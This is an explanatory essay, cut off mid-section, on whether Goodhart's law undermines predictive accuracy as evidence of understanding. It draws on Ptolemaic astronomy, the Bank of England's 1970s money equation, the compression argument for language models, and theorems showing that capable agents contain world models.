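# Goodhart's law and whether predicting well amounts to understanding

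## Goodhart's law, prediction and understanding

Goodhart's law is the claim that a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal, tends to lose its statistical link to that goal once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975 when writing about control of the money supply, and other writers have since applied it to prediction. People often treat a model's predictive accuracy as a sign of understanding because accuracy is easy to measure and understanding is not. If Goodhart's law applies here too, accuracy becomes a less reliable sign of understanding the harder people work to improve accuracy. Astronomy provides an early and well-documented case in which accurate prediction did not fully reflect understanding.

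### Ptolemy's epicycles

Claudius Ptolemy, who worked in Alexandria in the second century AD, placed a stationary Earth near the centre of the heavens in his *Almagest*. In his model, each planet moves on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves around a larger circle, the deferent. Together the circles reproduce the loops that planets trace against the stars, when they seem to stop, move backwards for a while and go on again. Ptolemy's procedure resembled modern model fitting. According to the biographical entry *Ptolemy (or Claudius Ptolemaeus)*, he listed the phenomena for each body, proposed a geometric model, derived its numbers from selected observations and built tables that gave the body's position on any date. The University of Oxford's *Ptolemy's system* describes how he compromised the simple assumptions of Greek astronomy where they did not match the observations.

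Around 1500, astronomers were still predicting with Ptolemy's model, which was some 1,350 years old. Gingerich (1975), in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, recomputed the thirteenth-century Alfonsine Tables and found that they used pure Ptolemaic theory, with a single epicycle for each outer planet. He then used the tables to generate daily positions for three centuries, and the results agreed closely with the almanacs of Johannes Stoeffler, the most successful almanac maker of his time. Gingerich concluded that the popular story that astronomers had kept the model working by piling epicycles on epicycles is a myth.

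The predictions were good for their time, though poor by modern standards. Stoeffler's error for Mars sometimes reached 5°, about ten times the width of the full Moon. But the Sun-centred system that Nicolaus Copernicus published in 1543 also missed Mars by nearly 5° in 1625. Gingerich's *Two Mythological Arguments*, published by Counterbalance, explains that the two systems are close to geometrically equivalent, so moving the centre to the Sun does not by itself improve accuracy. The fullest comparison of the two comes from the notebooks of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe. The tables in *Inference*'s *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* cover 301 occasions when Tycho checked both systems against a longitude he had observed. Copernicus came closer in 172 and Ptolemy in 122, with seven ties. Copernicus did much better on Mars, and Ptolemy on the Sun. In latitude, a body's distance above or below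 the Sun's yearly path, Ptolemy came closer in 118 of 198 comparisons.

Ptolemy's false account of the heavens fit so well mostly because much of it was true in a different form. Fitzpatrick of the University of Texas (2010), in *Ptolemy's Model of the Solar System*, shows that the scheme is equivalent to a Sun-centred one with off-centre circular orbits, which matches Johannes Kepler's later ellipses to a first approximation. The epicycle of an outer planet is the Earth's own orbit as it appears from the Earth. Ptolemy's model is therefore a weaker example of prediction without truth than its reputation suggests.

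The Moon is a stronger example. Ptolemy fitted his lunar model to the Moon's longitude, which it gave with reasonable accuracy. But the same geometry makes the Moon's distance from the Earth change by a factor of about two every month, so its apparent width should roughly double and shrink again. Anyone looking at the Moon can see that it doesn't, and Fitzpatrick calls the model "not even approximately correct".

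### From a money equation to a slogan

Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, and the Bank soon asked him to find out whether an equation could predict the British demand for money, meaning how much money people would hold given their incomes and the level of interest rates. The equation this work produced in 1970 looked stable. The Bank took this as one argument for changing its policy. If money holdings responded reliably to interest rates, the Bank could drop its direct limits on bank lending and rely on interest rates alone, which it did in 1971.

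Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that in 1972 and 1973 bank lending and broad money, a total that includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could account for. His equation had broken down within a couple of years. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributes much of the growth to the change of regime, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits. They bid so hard that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed.

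According to the memoir, the equation for narrow money, a smaller total that the Bank had not picked as its main measure, kept working. Other developed countries had similar trouble in those years, and Goodhart observed that the equation that failed worst was almost always the one for the definition of money the central bank had chosen to watch. This is far from a controlled experiment, but it suggests that choosing a measure contributed to the failure of its equation.

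Goodhart turned the observation into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the original wording: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The version most people know, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came two decades later in *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's paper on the audit of British universities.

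Something went missing between the two. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, points out that a regularity connects two things: a quantity that officials can observe and a state of the system that they care about and cannot observe directly. A "measure" is only one thing, and plenty of measures survive being targets. A thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room, and the thermometer reading stays as good as ever. The number of smallpox infections remained an excellent measure of progress against smallpox while health workers did everything they could to drive it down. On Davies's reading, Goodhart's law is about proxies for the hidden "internal states of complex systems", and its lesson is to aim at the thing one wants. (Davies sets the original episode in the targeting of the monetary base. Goodhart's own memoir has broad money. The point survives the slip.)

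For someone who only wants to predict tomorrow's temperature, accuracy is the goal rather than a proxy for it, as in the thermostat case, so a higher score is an improvement. Someone who wants to know whether a model understands how weather works is trying to infer a hidden internal state from an external number, which is the situation Davies describes.

Goodhart's law can apply even when the link was real at the start. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the law concerns genuine regularities which depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected. Similarly, people who forecast well may usually have understood their subject, but that pattern could still be a bad guide to whether a machine understands, if thousands of rounds of adjustment have tuned it for its forecasts.

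### Measuring predictive accuracy

Predictive accuracy is how closely a model's outputs match data that wasn't used to fit it. The data must be separate because a flexible enough model can reproduce any data it was fitted to. A list of last year's positions of Mars matches last year's observations perfectly but is useless for predicting next year's. Researchers therefore set aside part of their data, fit the model to the rest, and score it on the held-out part. Tycho's observations served as held-out data for the models of Ptolemy and Copernicus, who both died before he began observing.

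When a model outputs a number, the usual score is squared error. Take the difference between prediction and observation, square it, and average over all the cases. Squaring makes one large miss cost more than several small ones that add up to the same distance. On 1 May 1564 the seventeen-year-old Tycho compared his observations with two almanacs, one Ptolemaic and one Copernican. These were the errors for the three outer planets then known:

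| | Ptolemaic almanac | Copernican almanac |
|---|---|---|
| Mars | 2°40′ | 1°8′ |
| Jupiter | 2°10′ | 1°30′ |
| Saturn | 0°7′ | 2°24′ |
| Average error | 1.65° | 1.68° |
| Average squared error | 3.94 | 3.10 |

Ptolemy's average error is slightly lower, but his squared error is clearly higher, because his near-perfect prediction for Saturn does not offset two large misses. Even which system predicted better that night depends on the score used.

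Many models output probabilities instead, and there the usual score is log loss. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to whatever in fact happened, averaged over all cases. Suppose that it rains:

- a forecast of an 80% chance of rain scores −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22
- a forecast of a 10% chance of rain scores −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30

A lower log loss is better, and a score of zero would require predicting every outcome with certainty. On average, a forecaster scores best by stating the true probabilities. Developers also minimise log loss in next-token prediction, which trains a language model to give high probability to the next item in a text, such as a piece of a word.

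Both scores depend only on outputs, so a lucky guess, a lookup table and a law of nature score the same if they give the same numbers. A model's explanatory content, meaning what it implies about the causes or laws behind the data, affects the score only by changing the model's predictions on the test cases.

### What philosophers mean by understanding

There is far less agreement about understanding, starting with what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) calls it "a protean concept".

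Many accounts tie understanding to causes, laws or explanations. Strevens (2024) insists that a person must also grasp the explanation, even if it is correct. A pupil can recite that the Moon's gravity raises the tides without knowing what that means. Strevens proposes that grasping a property is roughly being able to recognise instances of it, so a pupil who grasps gravity can also recognise it in other cases.

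Woodward (1997) makes the demand for causes testable. A good explanation answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. It shows how the outcome depends on the conditions, not merely that the outcome was to be expected. Hitchcock and Woodward specify that the change must be an idealised intervention, in which someone sets the explaining variables from outside in a way that affects the outcome only through those variables. Controlled experiments are designed to approximate this.

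Ptolemy's model cannot be used to work out what the sky would look like if the Earth took two years to go round the Sun. In a Sun-centred model, that single change alters the loops of every planet at once. Ptolemy's model includes the Earth's motion separately in the epicycles of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, and nothing in the theory requires a change in one to bring a change in the others. It also leaves the relative sizes of the planets' orbits undetermined, as Fitzpatrick notes, because angles alone fix each planet's two circles only in proportion to each other. Copernicus could work out the sizes because he had a claim about what was moving; better predictions played no part.

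Other philosophers judge understanding by skill. Walters (2025), in *Prediction and the Goal of Understanding*, surveys several such accounts. On Alison Hills's view, someone who understands why something is so can, among other abilities, explain it in their own words and draw the right conclusion in a similar but not identical case. For Henk de Regt, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without performing exact calculations. A physicist who sees at once that a sealed can will burst in a fire, and why, meets this criterion for the theory of gases, while a computer that only calculates the pressure to six decimal places does not obviously meet it for any theory.

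Whether Ptolemy understood the planets depends on which of these accounts we accept. De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, argues that understanding is the ability to use a theory to generate predictions, for which the theory must be intelligible but need not be true. By that standard, an astronomer of 1500 who was fluent in epicycles understood the planets. By Woodward's standard, he understood at most the parts that the geometry happened to get right. The accounts require a grasp that a person can use on new questions, but they disagree about how much truth it must contain.

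A further ambiguity, about who or what has the understanding, causes more confusion than any of this. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, begins with AlphaFold 2, an AI system that has predicted the three-dimensional shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Beisbart suggests that perhaps the system can provide an understanding of protein folding, or perhaps it has such understanding itself. Either claim could be true without the other.

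A buyer of Stoeffler's almanac could look up the position of Mars without knowing any geometry, and the almanac itself had no understanding. If anyone understood, it was the people who could derive the tables. There may be no such people for a trained network, because its developers set up the training but did not work out the solution. Researchers can check whether the system understands by testing it under interventions or by looking inside it for a world model, an internal representation of a domain's states and the rules by which they change. They can check whether its users understand by asking them to explain without the system's help.

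### Accuracy as a proxy for understanding

Nobody can observe understanding directly, so people use predictive accuracy as a proxy for it. According to Goodhart's law, optimisation, meaning any process that selects for a higher score, tends to break the link between a proxy and its goal, which here is understanding. On this argument, the more a model's accuracy comes from optimisation, the weaker it is as evidence of understanding.

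Manheim and Garrabrant provide notation for Goodhart's law. G(s) is how well a state s of a system meets the true goal, and M(s) is its score on the proxy. A decision-maker who cannot see G keeps only the states where M(s) is at least a threshold c. A Goodhart effect occurs when this kind of optimisation makes the statistical relationship between M and G collapse, which can happen through any of four mechanisms. For prediction, s is a candidate model, M is its accuracy, and G is either the model's understanding or the understanding it gives its users. An argument is invalid if it switches between these two meanings of G.

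The conclusion is only that a superb score is not good evidence that a model understands its domain, which is a narrower claim than people sometimes make. A model with such a score may still understand the domain perfectly well.

Each premise has opponents. Some hold that nothing could predict a rich domain well without understanding it, which would make accuracy much more than a loose correlate. Others doubt that understanding is the goal, an old position in astronomy. In the preface he added to Copernicus's book in 1543, the theologian Andreas Osiander wrote that nobody could know the true causes of the heavenly motions, and that an astronomer might invent any hypotheses he liked as long as they gave the right positions. According to the Maricopa Community Colleges' *Hipparchus and Ptolemy*, Ptolemy himself may have meant his circles only as a device for calculation. Walters holds that,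 from an evolutionary point of view, understanding serves prediction, which would make it odd to treat accuracy as a stand-in for understanding.

### Where optimisation acts

Optimisation can act on a model's weights, on the choice among finished models, and on a whole research field.

Weights are the adjustable numbers inside a network. Training changes them step by step to reduce the loss on the training data. Ptolemy did something similar by hand, on a small scale, when he derived his parameters from observations. He had a handful of numbers per planet and could say what each one did in his model. A modern network can have billions of weights, and nothing in training favors weights that represent something in the world unless they also help reduce the loss.

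Developers then choose among models, usually by their scores on held-out data, which weakens the protection that held-out data gave. Suppose that twenty models each guess the results of the same 100 coin flips. None has any skill, yet the best of them will typically get about 59 right, and whoever picks it by its score will believe it has some skill. On a fresh set of flips, it would get about 50 right. Most developers know this and keep a separate test set for the end. This works only if nobody goes back to improve the model after seeing the result.

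Finally, research fields reward people with publication, funding, jobs and prizes. Protein scientists compare their models in a regular competition, which AlphaFold won in 2018 and AlphaFold 2 won in 2020, and such contests influence what ambitious people work on. Goodhart's own case most resembles this one. British banks changed their behaviour when the Bank of England changed the rules, and researchers can do the same when a score starts to decide careers. A network's weights do not respond to incentives in that sense, so anyone who extends the law from monetary policy to training needs to explain separately why the link between a score and what it measures should break there.

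Astronomy is a more instructive precedent than Strathern's universities for a field judged by a score. A sixteenth-century patron who paid strictly for accuracy would have had some reason to back Copernicus on Mars and Jupiter, and reason to stay with Ptolemy on the Sun, Venus and most latitudes. Gingerich argues that Copernicus was seeking a system whose parts fitted together, not greater accuracy. The large gain in prediction came more than sixty years later with Kepler's ellipses, each of which had the Sun at one focus.

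## The view that predicting well requires understanding

Kepler's ellipses predicted the planets' positions better than any earlier system because they were closer to the true orbits. Some people think prediction generally works this way. In their view, a system can make somewhat accurate predictions from crude regularities, but it can't predict a complex domain very well without having learned how that domain works. This claim is about the system that makes the predictions, not the people who use them.

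### One logical form for explanation and prediction

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim gave the view its classic philosophical support in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948). To explain an event, they held, is to deduce it from general laws and the particular conditions that came before it. One of their examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly because the heat reaches the glass first and widens the tube. It then rises quickly because, as it warms, it expands more than the glass does. Anyone who knows the laws of heat and expansion, and the facts about this thermometer, can deduce both movements.

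Someone who knew the same laws and facts beforehand could have predicted the drop by the same deduction. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction share one logical form and differ only in where a person starts. Someone explaining already knows the event and looks for the premises, while someone predicting has the premises and works out the event. Philosophers call this the symmetry thesis, and critics later offered counterexamples to it.

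Even if the thesis is right, it supports the view less than it seems to. Hempel and Oppenheim were discussing predictions that people derive from laws. The buyer of Stoeffler's almanac could also predict where Mars would be, but had no deduction to turn into an explanation. Defenders of the view still need a reason to think that a very accurate predictor must contain something like laws. The most popular one comes from the theory of data compression.

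### Prediction as compression

Suppose that Anna wants to send Ben a long text in as few binary digits, or bits, as possible. They have identical copies of a predictor that assigns a probability to every possible next symbol, so they can agree on a code that uses few bits for likely symbols and many for unlikely ones. The ideal length for a symbol with probability p is −log₂ p bits. A symbol with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a symbol with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. After Ben decodes each symbol, he gives it to his predictor to get the probabilities he needs to decode the next one. Most of the ideal lengths are not whole numbers, but arithmetic coding encodes the message as a whole and uses at most a couple of bits more than the ideal total.

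The code's average length per symbol is the log loss from the previous section, with logarithms to base 2 instead of natural ones. If it rains, encoding that outcome takes 0.32 bits under a forecast of an 80% chance of rain and 3.32 bits under a forecast of 10%. Lowering a predictor's log loss is therefore the same as shortening the code.

How short can the code get? If a random process produces the data, the average length is the sum of two quantities:

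average code length = H + D

H is the entropy of the process, the part of its behaviour that cannot be predicted even by someone who knows the probabilities. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from using the wrong probabilities. It is zero only if the predictor's probabilities match those of the process. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, H is 0.47 bits per toss. A predictor that treats the coin as fair has an average loss of one bit per toss, so D is 0.53.

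On this view, the largest savings in code length come from describing the process that made the data. Suppose a computer running a short program produces a million binary digits, about half of them ones. A predictor that has learned only the proportion of ones gives every digit a probability of 1/2, so the message still takes a million bits. A predictor that has worked out the program gets every digit right, and the message shrinks to roughly the length of the program. (The program's length has to be counted, because otherwise the whole message could be stored in the predictor and appear to compress to nothing.) Surface patterns shorten a code a little, but a learner under constant pressure to shorten its code should eventually describe the process itself.

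Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has been the best-known advocate of this argument. He set it out while he was the company's chief scientist, in a conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, recorded the day after GPT-4's release, according to NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023). In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he says that to compress data really well "you must extract all the hidden secrets which exist in it", and he calls text "a projection of the world". On this view, a network that compresses text well learns some representation of what produced the text, including people and their motives.

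Sutskever also cites evidence from a small network that OpenAI trained, before the first GPT model, to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The researchers found a single neuron in it that corresponded to the sentiment of the review. Angry reviews continue differently from happy ones, so tracking sentiment helped the network predict the next character. This shows that prediction can produce a representation of something behind the text. But sentiment is fairly easy to detect in a product review, so the result doesn't show that prediction brings out all the hidden secrets.

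The mathematics also supports a weaker conclusion than Sutskever's. When D is zero, the predictor's probabilities match those of the process, but quite different mechanisms can produce the same probabilities. If an Earth-centred system and a Sun-centred one give identical positions, they compress Tycho's observations equally well, apart from the length of the systems themselves. The system that is shorter to write down then gives the better overall compression, but it may not be the true one.

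A short description can also exist without any learner being able to find it in practice. If the program behind the million digits is a good cryptographic generator, no feasible test can distinguish its output from random digits, and no known training method would do better than 1/2. Actual training also stops well short of the shortest code, at a point where many surface patterns might account for most of the score. Experiments, such as those on simulated planetary orbits, are needed to determine how much of the underlying process a network has found by then.

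### The detective novel

Sutskever's best-known example, which needs no mathematics, comes from an October 2022 episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022). A system has read a mystery novel up to the last page, where the detective is about to announce the culprit's name, and has to predict the next word. A very good system might narrow it down to two or three people, as an attentive reader can. Sutskever thinks such a system must have understood "something very significant about the novel".

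The detective novel is a well-chosen example because the nearby words are almost no help. Any name in the book fits grammatically after "the murderer is", so a predictor has to piece together alibis and motives scattered over hundreds of pages. A system that reliably does this with new novels is drawing the right conclusion in cases it hasn't seen before, which is one of the abilities Hills requires of someone who understands.

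However, a system could name the culprit without understanding the story. People discuss the endings of famous mysteries online, so a system trained on the internet may have read the answer. With a new novel, it could still guess from patterns in the genre, such as the first suspect often being innocent.

Another problem is that predicting the culprit's name barely affects the score. Suppose the novel has 100,000 words and a good predictor needs an average of four bits per word, or 400,000 bits in total. Raising the culprit's probability from 1/10 to 1/2 saves log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, which is less than a thousandth of one per cent of the total. Two models could therefore have almost the same log loss even if only one of them had any idea who did it. A defender can fairly reply that once a model has made all the easy savings, only hard ones like this remain, so any further progress must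 come from them. But that argument applies only to the last stages of improvement, and gives no reason to infer understanding from any particular score before then.

In the same podcast, Sutskever calls understanding "a bit of a nebulous concept" that researchers have no direct handle on, whereas they can easily measure how well a network predicts text and then improve its score. The host, Spencer Greenberg, suggests that next-word prediction turns understanding into something researchers can optimise for, and Sutskever answers, "Precisely." This makes prediction a proxy for understanding, the kind of measure that Goodhart's law concerns. Sutskever, one of the proxy's most confident advocates, is betting that, unlike the Bank of England's equation, it will keep tracking its goal however hard people optimise for it.

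A training objective is different from the thoughts or computations it produces. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* uses this distinction in a good reply to the common criticism that a language model cannot understand anything because it only predicts the next token. According to a theory that neuroscientists call predictive coding, the human brain also learns by constantly predicting what it will sense next. A brain that faces a tiger predicts best if it has learned what tigers do. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a sum is thinking about numbers rather than reproduction.

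The reply shows that critics cannot infer a lack of understanding from a system's objective alone, but it does not support Sutskever's view. If the objective does not determine how the system works internally, nobody can infer understanding from it either.

### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, argues against the idea that a model trained on human text cannot become more intelligent than the humans who wrote it. He points out that predicting a text can take more ability than producing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two large prime numbers, each followed by its two factors. Whoever wrote the page picked the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. A predictor that reads from left to right meets the product first and has to factor it, which is far harder.

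Ordinary text poses milder versions of the same problem. Scientists can write a results section by recording what happened in their experiment, but predicting that section requires foreseeing how the experiment came out. Predicting the mistakes people make without trying requires knowing people well enough to tell which mistake is coming. Yudkowsky concludes that predicting internet text is "harder than being an actual human". On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sutskever also challenged the claim that next-token prediction cannot surpass human performance.

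If Yudkowsky is right, predicting internet text perfectly would take more knowledge of the world than the people who wrote it had. But no model predicts perfectly, and the best replies to him start from that fact. Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, agreed that the task has no ceiling at human level, but objected that its difficulty "does not inform us about what GPT-x will learn". Some people try to predict lottery numbers, Kulveit wrote, and we learn very little about them from the fact that the task is impossible. A system with limited computing power has to use it where it improves predictions. Given a list of huge products, it would do better to skip the factors and work on something easier to predict.

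Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, made the same point with a game. In his version of rock paper scissors, each player sees an encrypted copy of the opponent's move before choosing their own. To play perfectly, a player would have to break the encryption, which is in a sense harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. A trained player that wins 33% of the time has not broken it, since random play does equally well, so the difficulty of perfect play doesn't show what this player has learned.

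A reviewer who later returned to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* added that Yudkowsky's arguments are about the training task, whereas his title is about the trained models. The reviewer noted that by 2024 developers were also using synthetic data and human feedback, so a model trained only to predict human text had become of purely academic interest.

These objections seem right that we can't infer understanding from the task alone. They leave open a conditional version of the view, that if a system actually reaches a certain level of performance, it must have certain knowledge. To apply this version, we need to know which performance requires which knowledge. Several theorems about agents have this conditional form.

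### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of them comes from Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who argued in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. Their proof shows much less than this famous claim. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models* that, under several strong assumptions, the proof shows only that a regulator which makes its environment as orderly as possible must respond to each state with one fixed action rather than a random one. Conant and Ashby count this assignment of actions to states as a model.

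However, the action may be the same for every state. A guard who always keeps a door locked has a definite policy, but nobody could learn from it who comes to the door.

### What an agent's choices reveal

Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a theorem that avoids this flaw. They consider an agent that receives a goal and chooses actions based on what has happened so far. They ask what its choices must reveal about its environment if it can reach many different goals.

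The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with a fixed probability P, which doesn't depend on earlier states or actions. The agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions, and it always sees which state it is in. For example, the agent could be a robot in a building, where the rooms are states, the robot's moves are actions, and the doors sometimes stick.

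The simplest goals are to be in a certain state now, at the next step, or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these in a fixed order. A goal can also include alternative sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth, n, is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

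The agent does not have to be perfect. Its performance must satisfy a regret bound, which limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent:

chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

This must hold for every goal up to depth n. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would succeed half the time, this agent must succeed at least 40% of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about the agent's training or internal design, except that it does not choose at random.

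The proof works by questioning the agent. Suppose a door opens on 70% of attempts and we want to recover this number from the robot's behaviour. We give the robot the goal of trying the door ten times, returning to its starting place after each attempt. It must also bet, through its choice of action, on whether more than r attempts will succeed. We repeat the question for different values of r.

| r | Chance of at most r successes | Chance of more than r | Better bet |
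|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than r |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | more than r |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | at most r |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most r |

An optimal robot switches bets at r = 7. From this we can infer that the door's probability lies between about 0.65 and 0.74, even though the robot never states a probability. The range narrows roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of attempts.

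An imperfect agent may take the worse bet only when the two bets are close. With δ = 0.2, the worse bet's chance of winning must be at least 80% of the better one's. The bets aren't that close in any row of the table, so the robot still switches at 7. With δ = 0.5, the robot may take the worse bet at 6 and 7, so its behaviour gives a less precise estimate of the probability.

The theorem gives a limit on the error of the recovered estimate P̂:

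|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If a transition has probability 0.5, an agent that achieves 80% of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.2) at a goal depth of 101 must reveal that probability to within 0.08. At a depth of 10,001, the maximum error falls to 0.008. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9) must reveal the probability to within about 0.02 at that depth. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. For a transition with probability 0.001, the maximum error with δ = 0.2 and a depth of 101 is 0.005, five times the probability itself, so the agent may have no useful estimate of it.

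Richens and colleagues prove, however, that nobody can recover anything about the transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach immediately after its first action. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, so it makes the same choice whether two actions' chances of success are 90% and 60% or 9% and 6%.

The researchers also tried a simplified version of their procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes δ equal to 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This result is encouraging, although an environment with 20 states is very small.

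### Randomness, hidden states and average performance

Three papers from 2026 relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided that δ is below 1/2. The condition is there because an agent that chooses between the two bets by tossing a fair coin always achieves at least half the best possible success rate, and nothing can be learned from its choices.

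Cifuentes also covers environments that the agent cannot fully observe. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which is surprising because the agent must then know the probabilities of changes it cannot see. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the real states, whether or not the agent can tell them apart. There is no time limit, so after placing its bet the agent can wander at random until it has made enough attempts. It needs its knowledge only to choose the bet, and it may achieve the goal without ever noticing. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent in such an environment could be optimal without any world model. What the agent must know therefore depends a good deal on how the examiner words the goals.

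Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the demand for success on every goal with one for low regret on average, written δ̄. Nayebi ignores bets whose odds are nearly even, since a wrong choice there costs almost nothing and so reveals almost nothing. If we count only bets in which the better side has at least a 75% chance, the average error is at most about

1.73/√n + 1.5 δ̄

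plus a term of order 1/n. Deeper goals shrink the first part but not the second. An average regret of 2% leaves 0.03 in the limit however deep the goals are, whereas the limit of Richens and colleagues falls to zero for any δ below 1. This is the price of the weaker assumption.

Nayebi shows that when states are hidden, simple bets reveal only which outcome is more likely, so two environments with different probabilities can have the same optimal choice for every such bet. To recover these probabilities, an examiner has to offer the agent choices between a bet on the event and lotteries with known odds, and see at what odds it switches.

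*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that doesn't know which of several environments it is in. For example, two buildings might have identical corridors, with the exit on the left in one and on the right in the other. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must remember something that tells them apart, or it would turn the same way each time, but it might remember nothing else. Yamin and colleagues can decode how the environment responds to actions only if the agent's memory is also good enough to answer extra test questions about what each action leads to.

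### From the theorems to the claim

These theorems apply to agents that succeed at many goals and, for the central result, plan over many steps, not to systems that predict a single stream of data. Richens and colleagues define a world model as a sufficiently accurate estimate of the transition probabilities, which is itself a kind of predictive accuracy. Their theorem therefore shows that acting well requires predicting well, but not that predicting well requires understanding, as the view under discussion claims. A language model already outputs its probabilities for the next token, so nobody needs a procedure to extract them.

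The predictions that the theorem guarantees, however, are about the effects of the agent's own actions. A model trained on records of city life may learn that open umbrellas go with rain, and predict one from the other very accurately. An agent that tried to bring rain by opening umbrellas would fail. Success at many goals therefore requires knowledge of the effects of interventions, which accurate prediction from passive records does not require. That knowledge goes part of the way towards meeting Woodward's standard for explanation.

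Nayebi proves that the recovered probabilities do not in general determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. Suppose that 70% of patients recover with a drug and 50% without it. We cannot tell from these figures whether a given patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered anyway. Richens and colleagues add that an agent can be optimal for every goal without knowing which of two simultaneous changes causes the other. However, Richens and Tom Everitt had earlier proved (2024) that agents must have a causal model if they can adapt when the environment itself changes.

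Richens and colleagues say they have shown that a world model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. They decline to make "deeper epistemological claims about what the agent knows". Their caution is justified. A lookup table that listed the right action for every test goal would satisfy the theorem, and the procedure would recover the transition probabilities from it, but most people would hesitate to say that the table understood anything.

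A defender can answer that no such table could exist for a rich set of goals. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so an agent of realistic size must use something more compact than a list. The same compression argument is more convincing here than for a single stream of text, because the agent has many more cases to cover. But the proof needs only a small set of goals, n for each transition, and an agent might easily hold a table for those.

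The theorem matters to the debate about Goodhart's law because it holds for every agent that meets the regret bound, however its developers trained or selected it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's notation, let M be the success rate that an agent guarantees over deep goals, and let G be the accuracy of the transition probabilities that its choices reveal. Under the theorem's assumptions, M is a provably reliable proxy for G, since no amount of optimisation can produce an agent with a high M and a low G. The proxy is reliable because the goals test each transition in many ways in an environment that stays the same, and it is reliable only for what the goals test. Nayebi notes the same limit, that an agent's success cannot prove that it tells two situations apart if none of its goals depends on the difference between them.

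## The view that predictive accuracy is a proxy that fails under optimisation

An agent that must reach many different goals has few ways to succeed without knowing its environment, whereas a model that only has to score well on one kind of data may have many, including some that involve no understanding. Critics who apply Goodhart's law to prediction start from this difference.

### The argument in steps

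If understanding means the system's own grasp of its domain, the argument is:

1. Nobody can observe a model's understanding directly, so people judge it by predictive accuracy.
2. Accuracy and understanding are correlated, but a model can gain accuracy without gaining understanding.
3. Developers select hard for accuracy, through training, choice among models and competition between research groups.
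4. When people select hard for a proxy, its correlation with the goal tends to break down.
5. Therefore, high accuracy in a heavily optimised model is weak evidence that it understands its domain.

Few people dispute premises 1 and 3. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, illustrates premise 2. In its annual challenge, research groups competed to sort the photographs into 1,000 classes. A model had five guesses per photograph and was scored as correct if any of them matched the official label. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) point out in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a model shown a miniature schnauzer gets full marks if it guesses the correct breed plus tiger, pirate, shovel and fan. A model that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets nothing, even if the photograph shows a dog in a street.

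Premise 4 is Goodhart's law. Some critics draw the stronger conclusion that optimising for accuracy destroys a model's explanatory content. That would require understanding to fall as accuracy rises, but the correlation between the two can break down without understanding falling. Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms differ in whether they would cause such a fall.

The argument also applies to the people who use a model, and in their case premise 2 is hard to deny. A hospital can buy a trained network and get accurate predictions from it without anyone on its staff learning anything about disease.

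### Understanding plus noise

In the simplest mechanism, which Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional, noise alone is enough to make the proxy fail. Suppose a research group compares many weather models on last year's records. Each model's accuracy depends partly on how well it represents the weather and partly on luck, because last year suited some models better than others. The top-ranked model probably represents the weather well, but it probably also benefited from luck.

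We can write a model's accuracy as

M = G + ξ

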